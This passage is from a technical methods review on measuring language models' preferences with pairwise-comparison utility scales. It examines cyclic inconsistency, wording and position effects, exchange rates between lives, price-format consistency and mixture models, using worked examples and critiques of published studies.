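To test whether a difference between topics exceeds chance, the analyst can shuffle the topic labels among the outcomes, keeping each topic the same size, and recompute the statistic many times. The labels must be shuffled among outcomes rather than pairs, because an outcome's peculiarities affect every pair that contains it. The test has little power when there are few outcomes. The four gifts in the example can be split into two groups of two in only three ways, so the p-value can't be lower than one third, however large the effect.

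Shuffling the topic labels also assumes that topics are otherwise alike. If the outcomes about catastrophes all have the lowest utilities and the fitted curve has the wrong shape in that range, the residuals will cluster more by the real labels than by shuffled ones, even though topic has no effect. Shuffling only among outcomes with similar utilities guards against this.

### Splitting the log-odds into two parts

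The Hodge decomposition starts from the log-odds, whereas all the measures above start from a fitted scale. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) introduced it to ranking problems in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*. When every pair has data and equal weight, it gives the same split into scores and a cyclic part that an earlier section used to measure cyclic strength.

It helps to think of scores as heights. If $L(x,y)$, the log-odds of $x$ over $y$, is the climb from $y$ to $x$, then any round trip should end at the height where it began. For a triad, the net climb is

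$$c(x,y,z)=L(x,y)+L(y,z)+L(z,x),$$

which Jiang and colleagues call the curl. A Bradley-Terry scale requires it to be zero for every triad.

The decomposition finds the scores whose differences come closest to the log-odds in squared error, and the remainder is the cyclic part. For example, a triad with $L(x,y)=1$, $L(y,z)=1$ and $L(x,z)=0.5$ has a curl of $1+1-0.5=1.5$. The best scores are 0.5 for $x$, 0 for $y$ and $-0.5$ for $z$.

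| Pair | Log-odds | Explained by scores | Cyclic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x$ over $y$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $y$ over $z$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x$ over $z$ | 0.5 | 1 | $-0.5$ |
| Sum of squares | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the total squared size. The cyclic part accounts for 0.75 of the 2.25, or one third.

These log-odds correspond to probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.62, the same triad used earlier to show that moderate transitivity can fail without a cycle. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, restate the grades of transitivity as limits on the curl. When $L(x,y)$ and $L(y,z)$ are both at least zero, strong transitivity allows a curl up to the smaller of the two, moderate transitivity up to the larger, and weak transitivity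 up to their sum. Here the limits are 1, 1 and 2. The curl is 1.5, which exceeds the first two limits but not the third, so choices can have a large cyclic share and still give a clear ranking. In the example with horses and kayaks, the cyclic share is one half, and again no three outcomes form a cycle.

For locating misfit, the most useful fact is that in a complete matrix the cyclic part of a pair is an average of curls:

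$$C(x,y)=\frac1N\sum_z c(x,y,z).$$

A pair has a large cyclic part when the triads that contain it are inconsistent in the same direction. Summing $C(x,y)^2$ over the pairs that include a given outcome, or over the pairs that link two topics, shows where the cyclic part is concentrated. Without the squares, the sum for each outcome would again be zero.

Okahara and colleagues' model also lets measured features of a pair of outcomes explain some of the cyclic part, and it gives the share that each feature accounts for. One such feature equals the score gap when the two outcomes share a topic and zero when they don't, which amounts to the separate slopes above. A feature of a single outcome, such as its topic or length, can't explain any of the cyclic part because it only changes that outcome's score. Okahara and colleagues apply the model to dominance among animals. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*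 (2026) uses a similar split, with a Bradley-Terry term and a cyclic term, in a model of human preferences for aligning language models.

Sampling noise is mostly cyclic, so the cyclic share needs a correction before it can be treated as misfit. With 50 outcomes, one scale has 49 free scores to fit 1,225 pairs, so 96% of the noise is cyclic. With 20 answers to an evenly matched pair, the observed log-odds have a variance of about 0.2. If the true log-odds follow one scale exactly and have a mean square of 2, noise alone makes the cyclic share about 9%. Lopsided pairs raise this share because their log-odds are noisier. Computing log-odds from token probabilities instead of sampled answers avoids most of this noise.

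Okahara and colleagues point out that when the log-odds have a cyclic part, a Bradley-Terry fit to wins and losses does not in general recover the score part, even if every pair has the same number of answers. The fit and the decomposition happen to agree for the triad above. For the horses and kayaks, the gap between the better and plain versions is 0.85 in the fit and 1.10 in the decomposition. An analyst should therefore not mix residuals from one method with scores from the other.

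### When some pairs have no data

When some pairs in the matrix have no data, the cyclic part splits into a local part and a global part. The local part consists of inconsistencies around triads in which all three pairs have data. The global part consists of inconsistencies around longer loops and leaves every complete triad consistent.

Suppose an analyst has queried only four pairs among four outcomes, and the language model picks $w$ over $x$, $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $w$, each with log-odds of 1. No triad is complete, so checking triads for cycles or curls finds nothing. The global cyclic part accounts for all of the data. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the fit predicts 0.5 for each queried pair, although the true probability is 0.73. Singh and Davidov state that their residual test needs an inconsistent complete triad to detect misfit, but this example shows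 that any closed loop of queried pairs can reveal it.

Querying $w$ against $y$ would complete two triads, with curls $2-L(w,y)$ and $2+L(w,y)$. These can't both be zero, so at least one triad would be inconsistent. A nonzero global part is thus a sign of inconsistent triads with comparisons still missing. In a complete matrix, the global part is always zero.

Jiang and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that if the local part is large and the global part small, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable but the order of distant ones can be trusted. Their example is diners who disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The rule makes sense if most of the data come from closely ranked pairs. It fails when every pair has been compared, because the global part is then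 zero even if the inconsistent triads include items from both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

Language model studies that choose their pairs adaptively fall between these cases. According to Xu and colleagues, random sampling avoids a global part if the share of queried pairs is far above $1/\sqrt N$, which is 4.5% for 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues' procedure queries about 7% of pairs by default. That is not far above 4.5%, and the pairs are not random, so a global part could well be present. Researchers can compute the global part without new queries, but they need new queries to show which outcomes cause it.

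### Dominance pairs

In a dominance pair, one outcome offers more of something good and the two are otherwise the same, so hardly anyone would dispute which is better. For example, receiving \$800,000 is better than receiving \$600,000, and saving ten people is better than saving five of them.

In a rerun of Mazeika and colleagues' experiments comparing sums of money with lives saved, the utility scales fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini sometimes put \$600,000 above \$800,000. The models ordered such pairs correctly when asked about them directly.

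Noise is part of the explanation. In a fit to 500 outcomes with about 9,000 queried pairs, each outcome is compared with about 36 others. With 20 answers per pair, the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 0.12. The model may choose \$600,000 and \$800,000 almost equally often over other outcomes, since few choices between money and a human life depend on which of those sums is offered. If those choices imply a gap of only 0.1 between the two scores, noise will reverse their order about one time in five.

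More data would correct the order but not the predicted probability. A gap of 0.1 predicts that the larger sum wins 52% of the time, but the language model almost always picks it. Adding a direct comparison that the larger sum wins 20 times out of 20 would raise the prediction only to about 56%, because the fit also has to match about 700 other answers for each sum. The horses and kayaks show the same pattern in a milder form.

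Dominance pairs make good test items because the analyst knows the right answer without relying on the fit. In most pairs, a conflict between the scale and the observed choices could mean that the scale is wrong or that the sample is unrepresentative by chance. In dominance pairs, the language model's direct answers are close to unanimous, so 20 of them are enough to establish what it chooses, and a predicted probability near or below one half for the better option is an error in the scale. If the model also gets the direct question wrong, the problem is how it reads the prompt, and its other answers are suspect too. The items are also easy to produce, since ten sums of money give 45 pairs.

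Pairs that differ only in amount should stay out of the general accuracy figure, because easy pairs inflate it. An analyst can also prevent reversals by making utility a rising function of the amount, with one curve for money and another for lives. This needs fewer parameters and reduces noise, but it removes part of the test, because the fit can no longer rank \$600,000 above \$800,000. The predicted probabilities are still worth checking, since a curve that rises too slowly will predict a nearly even split.

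## Do the residuals come from wording, option order or question format?

Analysts usually combine answers to several versions of a question before they fit a scale. They swap the two options, vary the wording or, less often, ask for a price instead of a choice. If a language model's utilities change between versions, the combined data can show flattened probabilities, topic effects and cycles, even if each version fits a scale of its own perfectly.

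### Separate fits against a pooled fit

Suppose an analyst uses two wordings, and a separate Bradley-Terry scale fits the answers to each one exactly. The horse scores 1 and the kayak scores 0 in both. The \$10 scores $-2$ in the first wording and 2 in the second, perhaps because the second wording mentions an unpaid bill.

| Pair | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horse over kayak | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
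| Kayak over \$10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Horse over \$10 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The pooled column violates strong transitivity, because the model chooses the horse over the \$10 at a rate of 0.61, which is below the 0.73 at which it chooses the horse over the kayak. An unequal-variance fit would assign the \$10 a large variance, even though its utility is fixed within each wording.

Pooled residuals can miss a wording effect entirely. A pooled fit that predicts 0.50 for the kayak against the \$10 has a residual of zero for that pair, yet it is off by 0.38 in each wording. The analyst should score predictions against the answers to each wording separately. In this example, even a table that matched every pooled frequency would have an average log loss of 0.65, compared with 0.44 for the two separate scales.

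The test works as follows:

1. Hold out some pairs completely, in every wording and both option orders.
2. Fit one scale to all the remaining answers, then a separate scale to the remaining answers in each wording.
3. Predict the held-out answers with both, and compute the log loss for each wording.
4. Simulate answers from each fit to find the loss it would have if it were correct.

If the separate fits come close to their simulated loss and the pooled fit does not, utility depends on the wording. If the separate fits also miss their simulated loss, there is a problem within each wording, and pooling explains at most part of the pooled fit's excess loss.

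With four wordings, a scale fitted to one wording uses only a quarter of the answers, so the fair comparison is with a single scale fitted to a random quarter of the answers from all four wordings.

It also helps to fit a model between the two, with one set of scores and one slope per wording:

$$L_w(x,y)=b_w\,[s(x)-s(y)].$$

Here $L_w(x,y)$ is the log-odds of choosing $x$ over $y$ in wording $w$. Four wordings add only three parameters. If this model predicts as well as the separate fits, the same utilities describe choices under every wording, and the wording changes only how consistently the language model chooses the outcome with higher utility.

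Published evidence suggests that misfit occurs within a single wording as well as between wordings. Chawla and colleagues still found misfit after fixing both wording and order. Buchanan and Foster tried three wordings of their question about financial assets, and Qwen 3 8B's choices formed cycles in all of them. Cycles made up 4.3% of scored triads with the standard prompt, 6.0% with a compact table and 9.9% with neutral synonyms. They computed these rates separately for each wording, so pooling can't have created the cycles, though changing the wording more than doubled the rate.

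### Stating what each option gives up

The best-known dispute about wording concerns exchange rates between human lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of saving various numbers of people from each country or religion. For each group, they then fitted a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number saved. The exchange rate is the number of lives in one group that has the same utility as one life in another.

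In 2025 a critic used the released code to rerun the experiment on GPT-4o, once with the original template and once with a modified one. In the original, one option might be that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness, and the other that 500 Muslims are saved. The modified template adds to each option that the people in the other option die, so the first becomes that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die.

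| Group | Original template | With the cost stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a Nigerian life, in Japanese lives | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Value of a US life, in Japanese lives | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Value of a Muslim life, in atheist lives | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Value of a Christian life, in atheist lives | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The implied rate fell from 6.2 to 1.7 US lives per Japanese life, and from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life. The order of the groups did not change. Exchange rates are exponentials of utility gaps, so they exaggerate small differences in utility, but the gaps shrank too. If utility rises at the same rate for every group, the gap between Japanese and US lives fell by about 70%, and the gap between atheist and Christian lives by about 80%. The rates are not very precise. The published figure for Christians and atheists is roughly 10 to 1, not 5.9.

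Mazeika replied that the reworded options describe different states of the world. In the original prompt, the language model has to compare two pieces of news against an assumed baseline, and it isn't told that choosing one group condemns the other. The two questions do differ, because news that someone in the United States has survived malaria, for example, also suggests that malaria is spreading there. A person could therefore welcome it less than the same news from Nigeria without valuing the American less.

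But this defence weakens the original interpretation. If the prompt asks about news, a rate of 6.2 doesn't measure how much the model values one life relative to others. Mazeika also argues that the questions about terminal illness already imply that only one group is saved. If so, the added sentences add no information, and the fall in the rates is a framing effect. Either way, a scale fitted to choices under one version mispredicts choices under the other. Mazeika accepts that the models have no single utility function, and reports that the rates move much closer to 1 when a model reasons before answering.

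Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when both versions state the same probability. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked seven language models whether someone should go ahead with a treatment, an investment or a similar decision. One version might give a 60% chance of success, and another a 40% chance of not succeeding. The models could recommend yes, no or uncertain. The recommendation differed between the two versions in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, and the differences exceeded the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

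The answer switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of the comparisons. All the other changes were into or out of "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" when the prompt mentioned success to "no" when it mentioned failure. A forced choice between two outcomes has no "uncertain" option, so a similar effect there would probably change the strength of a preference more often than its direction. GPT-4o's exchange rates changed in the same way.

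### High correlations and unstable magnitudes

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether utilities stay similar when the questions are reworded. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typos, replaced the option letters with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and rephrased the request, for instance as "Which of these choices would you select?" They reported high correlations between the mean utilities from each version, for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

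These correlations don't conflict with the shift in exchange rates. None of these changes added information about what the language model would give up by choosing an option, so they were milder. A correlation can also miss changes in magnitude that matter here. If one wording doubled every utility, the correlation would be exactly 1, but a choice probability of 0.73 would become 0.88.

A wide spread of utilities can also keep the correlation between two wordings high even when many close comparisons change. Suppose the utilities on a long list have a standard deviation of 2, and a new wording shifts each one independently by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between the two wordings is still 0.97, because the list runs from asteroid impacts to kayaks and the shifts are small by comparison. But the gap between any two outcomes changes by a root-mean-square amount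 of about 0.7, so a gap of 0.5 would reverse about a quarter of the time. If saving ten times as many people raises utility by 1, a change of 0.7 changes an exchange rate by a factor of five.

Mazeika and colleagues compare their correlations with those of randomly generated utilities. This rules out the possibility that any two lists would correlate highly, but it doesn't test the utilities' magnitudes. To test those, the analyst can use the utilities fitted to one wording to predict the choice probabilities in another, then compare the loss with that of a scale fitted to the second wording.

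In their film study, Jee and Shaw asked the larger model from each of four companies to choose between pairs of films under four wordings. Three wordings asked which film the model preferred, which it liked more, and which was closer to its taste. The fourth asked it to recommend one to a general audience. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry scale to the 4,000 comparisons for each wording and found that the recommendation wording produced a different ranking from the preference wordings.

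Preferring one film and recommending another is hardly incoherent, since a person can love a slow four-hour film and still not recommend it to strangers. But an analyst shouldn't treat recommendation and preference as two measurements of one quantity. If the recommendation wording shifts choices towards popular films, a fit that pools both wordings will leave residuals that cluster by popularity, which a test for topics would detect.

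Rank correlations between wordings also need a noise ceiling, which is the correlation between two runs of the same wording. Sampling error keeps it below 1. If two runs correlate at 0.95 and two wordings at 0.94, the rewording has barely changed the ranking. If the wordings correlate at only 0.82, the rewording has changed the ranking by more than sampling error would, even though 0.82 would pass the 0.80 threshold that Jee and Shaw set for agreement between their preference wordings.

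The date and time of a query can matter too. In the exchange-rate rerun, identical requests to GPT-4o-mini sometimes returned about a 60% probability for one option and sometimes about 10%, and the same value tended to persist over several calls. An analyst who runs one wording in the morning and another in the afternoon could mistake such a change for a wording effect. Randomly mixing the wordings within each batch prevents this.

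### What averaging over option order does

Suppose the log-odds of $x$ over $y$ are $g$ when position has no effect, and coming first adds $b$ to an option's log-odds. The model picks $x$ with log-odds $g+b$ when $x$ comes first and $g-b$ when it comes second. With $g=1$ and $b=3$, the probabilities of picking $x$ are 0.98 and 0.12. Their average is 0.55, but the probability without a position effect would be 0.73.

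| Log-odds gap | No position effect | Position shift of 3, both orders averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Averaging flattens choice probabilities most for close pairs. A Bradley-Terry scale that matched the averaged frequency of 0.55 for neighbouring outcomes, one unit apart, would predict only 0.69 for outcomes four units apart, where the averaged frequency is 0.87. Lapses have the opposite effect because they lower the probabilities for distant pairs. Adaptive sampling makes the flattening worse because it samples close pairs more often.

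A constant shift changes only the curve that turns utility gaps into probabilities. A shift that varies from pair to pair can do more damage, and there is some evidence that it does vary. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. The model favoured the first document in all ten prompt templates, but the average shift ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 in log-odds, depending only on the template. The shift tended to be larger when the two documents were identical except for the recommended word.

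The task used conflicting instructions rather than preferences, and only 13 word pairs. But if preference prompts behave similarly, the position shift would be larger when "five people are saved" is compared with "ten people are saved" than when either is compared with "you receive a kayak". Averaging the two orders would then pull choice probabilities toward 50% more for pairs within a topic than for pairs across topics, which an analyst could easily mistake for a topic effect.

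Buchanan and Foster correct for order on the log-odds scale, which avoids the problem even if each pair has its own shift. This correction requires token probabilities, or enough sampled answers to estimate both log-odds.

### Indifference or bias?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects reflect indifference. GPT-4o answers "A" when choosing between \$3,000 and a car, whichever option comes first. When the sum is \$10,000 it picks the money in both orders, and when the sum is \$1,000 it picks the car in both. On this view, a language model always answers "A" because it is indifferent and the prompt doesn't allow a tie, so it is correct to average the two orders and record 0.5. They also find that utility models predict held-out choices much better after this averaging.

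A simple position bias would produce the same results. With a constant shift of 3, the model usually chooses by position when the utility gap is smaller than 3 and by content when it is larger. The car could be worth somewhat more or less than \$3,000 to the model and still lose whenever it comes second. Averaging should also improve predictions in this case, because it removes an effect unrelated to the outcomes.

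The two readings differ in what they predict for the log-odds. Let $L_1$ be the log-odds of $x$ when it comes first and $L_2$ when it comes second. Then

$$g=\frac{L_1+L_2}{2},\qquad b=\frac{L_1-L_2}{2}.$$

If the model chooses by position when it is indifferent, $b$ should be large when $g$ is near zero and disappear when the preference is firm. If the position effect is a constant bias, $b$ should be about the same for all pairs.

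The analyst can also leave out the pairs in which the answer follows position and fit a scale to the rest, so that the outcomes in each omitted pair are scored only from their comparisons with other outcomes. Under the indifference reading, the two outcomes in each omitted pair should have nearly equal scores. Under the bias reading, their scores can differ, and the difference should match $g$. To decide between the readings, the analyst can compare the log loss from predicting 0.5 for every omitted pair with the log loss from the scale's predictions.

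One pair from the exchange-rate rerun favours the bias reading. Given a choice between saving a Muslim's life and receiving \$30, GPT-4o-mini chose the \$30 with 68% probability when the life was listed first, and the life with 99.999% probability when the life was listed second. Averaging the probabilities gives the life 66%, which looks like mild indifference. Averaging the log-odds gives 5.4, or a probability above 99%. The log-odds average agrees better with the fitted scale, which ranked nearly all sums of money below the lives. The example is fragile, though, because identical calls with this prompt returned different probabilities, and Mazeika found that the model always chose the life.

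Buchanan and Foster measured position effects by offering the same financial asset as both A and B, so that indifference was the only sensible answer. Their index is 1 if the model is equally likely to choose either letter and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, at 0.836, which corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that this bias has no economic consequence, because it appears only when the assets are identical and either answer gives the same result. The test can't establish that, since a constant bias would also be most visible when the options are equal. Their other results suggest that the bias could matter for some models. Ministral 3 8B scored 0.088, which implies a shift of about 3 in log-odds. They estimate that an extra ten percentage points of expected return raises the log-odds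 by at most 1 for this model. If the shift were the same in every question, Ministral would pick the first asset about 90% of the time even when the second offered ten points more at the same risk. Its perfect score for choosing better assets doesn't rule this out, because they removed the position effect before computing that score.

### Letters that stay with an outcome

Labels can also bias choices. In the standard prompt, A always comes first and B second, so swapping the outcomes changes both the letter and position of each, which cancels both effects. Designs that assign letters at random need more care.

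Suppose an analyst labels the horse K and the kayak Q, and keeps these letters when swapping the order of the options. If the language model favours K over Q by 0.5 in log-odds, the horse gets that advantage in both orders. It would then win 62% of the time even if the two options were truly tied, and collecting more answers to the same prompts wouldn't correct this. The kayak might have a favoured letter in its next comparison and an unfavoured one in the one after, so the bias changes from pair to pair and no set of scores can account for it.

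Chawla and colleagues label their items with randomly assigned letters, which protects better against letter preferences the more often the letters change. If each pair kept the same letters across all its wordings and orders, a letter preference could look like a residual specific to that pair, and testing within a fixed wording and order would not remove it. If three outcomes have equal scores and the letters in each pair give one outcome or the other a random advantage of 0.5, a quarter of the possible combinations form a cycle, and the average shortfall from strong transitivity is about 0.09. That is as large as the biggest excess they report, although the average over all triads would be lower because most outcomes have scores that are further apart.

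Drawing new letters for every prompt turns this bias into ordinary noise. A balanced design removes it by presenting each pair in four versions, so that each outcome appears in each position under each letter. Fitch used a similar four-way design to separate the effects of position from those of source labels and the model's general bias toward certain words. For existing data, the analyst can add one score per letter to the Bradley-Terry model and check whether the held-out loss falls. Buchanan and Foster replaced A and B with randomly selected labels and found no meaningful difference, so the effect may be small for some models.

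### Adding an option that nobody should want

A scale fitted to pairs might not describe choices from longer menus. In the logit model, the odds of $x$ against $y$ stay the same when a third option joins the menu, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster tested it by adding an asset with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the original two. Their index is

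$$I=\frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}},$$

where $D$ is the change in the log-odds between the original assets. No change gives a score of 1.

The averages ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a change of about 2.7 in log-odds, enough to turn an even split into a 94 to 6 split. Models with strong position effects also tended to score badly here, and Buchanan and Foster suggest that the same sensitivity to layout causes both.

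However, the index gives decisive models worse scores. One percentage point of expected return moves Gemma's log-odds by about 1.5 and Llama's by about 0.04. The useless third asset has about the same effect as 2 percentage points of expected return for Gemma and 4 for Llama, so Llama may have the larger distortion even though it has the best score.

How much this failure rules out depends on how often the model picks the third asset. If utilities have any fixed joint distribution, adding an option can't make the model more likely to choose any of the others. A third asset that the model picks 1% of the time can therefore lower each original asset's probability by at most one percentage point. A shift from 50% to 94% would contradict every random-utility model, including a mixture of rankings, unless utilities change with the menu, while a shift from 99.0% to 98.5% would contradict none.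 Neither change would show up in residuals from pairs, because those prompts never include a third option.

### Prices against price differences

An analyst can also ask for a number instead of a choice. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six language models a short description of a traveller or tenant and asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. In a second kind of question, they presented two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

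A model's answers to different question formats should agree if they reflect one utility scale in dollars. Suppose a model says that someone would pay \$300 for a plain hotel room and \$500 for a better one, and the listed prices are \$250 and \$400. The plain room then leaves a surplus of \$50 and the better one a surplus of \$100, so the better room's price could rise by \$50 before the person became indifferent. If the model instead says that this price would have to fall by \$20 to make the person indifferent, that answer implies that the person prefers the plain room, while the earlier answers imply that they prefer the better one.

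Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and fitted a separate dollar value for each item, without assuming how features such as travel time affect it. They ran the test separately for nine groups of questions, three descriptions in each of the three markets. The test rejected a single scale in all nine groups for five models and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B, or 49 of the 54 tests. The typical error left after fitting the best scale was 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels.

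Hotels may not be a harder subject for the models. The hotel test had only three items, so three free values had to fit 23 average answers, while the flight test had 19 free values to fit 38 average answers. Hotel prices also ranged from \$100 to \$1,000 a night, for rooms rated from half a star to five stars.

Two further checks show whether the inconsistency arises within one question format or between formats. The first uses only price-difference questions. It compares the direct answer for offers A and C with the sum of the answers for A and B and for B and C, which tests the additivity condition in dollars. The second compares the direct answer with the difference between the maximum prices for A and C.

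| Model | Direct difference disagrees with sum of steps | Direct difference disagrees with maximum prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 41.7% |

Chance alone would produce about 5% in each column. Every model's answers disagree more often between formats than within one, but only Qwen comes close to passing the check within a format. Its low rates may be misleading, because it has the largest errors of the six models for flights and hotels. Its answers therefore probably vary more from one call to the next, which makes real disagreements harder to detect.

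Most of the disagreements are about the size of a preference rather than its direction. The two formats clearly favoured opposite offers in 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. The test also assumes that utility equals an item's value minus its price. That assumption fails for someone with a fixed budget, and several of the descriptions mention keeping costs low. A person might be willing to pay \$500 for a room in principle and still refuse to give up \$100 of savings for it. Some of the rejections could reflect a reasonable view of how people treat money, though that wouldn't easily explain why direct differences so often disagree with the sum of their steps.

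## Do several orderings or several dimensions fit better than one scale?

Some misfit remains when an analyst holds the wording and option order constant, so it may come from how the language model ranks the outcomes. A mixture model assumes each answer follows one of several hidden orderings. A multidimensional model gives each outcome several scores, so different aspects can decide different comparisons. Unlike a Bradley-Terry scale, both models can produce cycles.

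### A mixture of orderings

Chawla and colleagues allow up to five orderings, which they call components. For each answer, the language model follows component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$p_k(x,y)=\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\Lambda\big(s_k(x)-s_k(y)\big),\qquad \Lambda(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Each component has its own scores $s_k$ and lapse rate $\alpha_k$. The overall choice probability is the weighted average, $p(x,y)=\sum_k \pi_k\,p_k(x,y)$. For 50 outcomes, a five-component mixture has 254 free parameters (245 scores, five lapse rates and four weights), compared with 49 for the Bradley-Terry model and 98 for the unequal-variance Thurstone model.

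The number of components is not fixed in advance. The prior works like breaking a stick of length 1. The first component takes a random share of the stick, the second takes a random share of what is left, and so on until the fifth takes the remainder:

$$\pi_k=v_k\prod_{h<k}(1-v_h),\qquad v_k\sim\text{Beta}(1,\gamma)\ \text{ for } k<5.$$

The first share averages $1/(1+\gamma)$, which is 91% when $\gamma$ is 0.1 and 67% when it is 0.5. The prior therefore favours a few large components, but enough data can override it.

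Chawla and colleagues summarise the fitted weights by an effective number of components, $\exp(-\sum_k\pi_k\log\pi_k)$. Two equal weights give 2, and weights of 90% and 10% give 1.38. The table shows their estimates, with an asterisk where the fitting algorithm converged poorly.

| Model | City populations | Half-lives | Jokes | Moral dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.11 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 2.85 |
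| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.18 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.99 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 4.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.03 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 2.81* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.93 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.86 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 2.43 |

Most of the 95% intervals extend less than 0.05 on either side of the estimate. They are calculated assuming the mixture model is right, so they can't be used to test whether the orderings exist.

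Chawla and colleagues tested whether the method can recover known components by simulating data from mixtures of one, two, three and five orderings. With one ordering, the estimated scores matched the true ones almost exactly. In an example with five, the correlation was still 0.95, but the scores of the smaller components were less accurate and the method underestimated the lapse rates. Recovery failed when there were many components with similar scores or when most answers were lapses. They conclude that the method works for up to four components, although the settings they list do not include four.

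Four of the 28 estimates of the effective count are above 4, which requires a fifth component. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas is 4.89, close to the maximum of 5, so the fit might have used more components if the maximum had been higher.

All the simulated data came from the mixture model itself, so the simulations don't show how many components the method would find if a language model followed one scale with unequal variances. An outcome with a large variance ranks high on some draws and low on others, and a mixture can reproduce this pattern by placing the outcome high in one component and low in another. An analyst could test this by simulating answers from an unequal-variance fit, fitting the mixture to them and counting the components.

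Differences between wordings could also create components, because the mixture is fitted to each pair's wins summed over four wordings and both option orders. Two of the wordings give the language model a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes, and two do not. If the role changed the ordering, the fit would have two components of equal weight and an effective count of 2. GPT-OSS 20B has effective counts of 1.99 and 2.00 on two tasks. That may be a coincidence, but fitting the wordings separately would show whether it is.

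### The orderings behind the moral dilemmas

In the runaway-car task, the "winner" of each comparison is the person the car hits. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering, in which it tends to save children and pregnant women and to sacrifice executives and criminals. Chawla and colleagues call this ordering vulnerability-protective.

They also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that posed the same kind of dilemma. The largest human component, with 59% of the weight, resembles Gemma 4 31B's ordering (rank correlation 0.68). The second, with 26%, is roughly the reverse of that ordering, with doctors, executives and people who cross legally ranked above children and pregnant women. The remaining 15% is unrelated to Gemma 4 31B's ordering.

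Gemma 3 12B has two components of similar weight, and neither is easy to interpret. One corresponds to saving pregnant women but sacrificing children in strollers. The overall rankings of the two Gemma models are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

Components can also match across language models whose overall rankings differ. Chawla and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B as an example, and argue that a single ranking per model hides such agreement. But some matches will occur by chance. There are at least 20 pairs of components across these two models. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 50 items have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the highest of 20 such correlations would typically be around 0.27.

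### Predicting pairs that the fit has not seen

A model with 254 parameters should fit its own data better than one with 49, so the fair test is how well each predicts held-out pairs. Chawla and colleagues used the five-fold test described earlier to compare the mixture with Bradley-Terry scales with and without a lapse rate. They report the reduction in mean squared error relative to the plain Bradley-Terry scale. Sampling noise in the held-out frequencies adds the same amount to every model's error on average, so it cancels in this difference.

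The mixture matched or beat both single-scale models in most of the 28 combinations of model and task. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas. This is good evidence that one score per outcome misses something shared across pairs, since a quirk of a single pair can't help predict a different pair.

It is weaker evidence for several orderings, because the test leaves out the unequal-variance Thurstone model, which has fewer than half as many parameters. The size of the gain also doesn't closely follow the number of components. Chawla and colleagues estimate more than two components on city populations for four of the seven language models, including 4.86 for OLMo 3 7B, although they explain the small gains on city populations and jokes by saying that these tasks have close to one component.

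### One component, but still not one scale

Eight of the 28 estimates in the table are 1.00, meaning one component, yet the transitivity test rejected a single scale with equal noise in all eight cases. If several orderings caused the violations, the violations should be much smaller in these eight cases than in the others. The excess deficit, which measures how far choices fall short of strong transitivity beyond what noise predicts, averages 0.033 in these eight cases and 0.041 in the other 19 with a reported value.

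The mismatch between the number of components and the excess is clearest for half-lives. OLMo 3 7B has one component but an excess of 0.077, the fifth largest of all, while DeepSeek-R1 14B has about four components and an excess of only 0.021.

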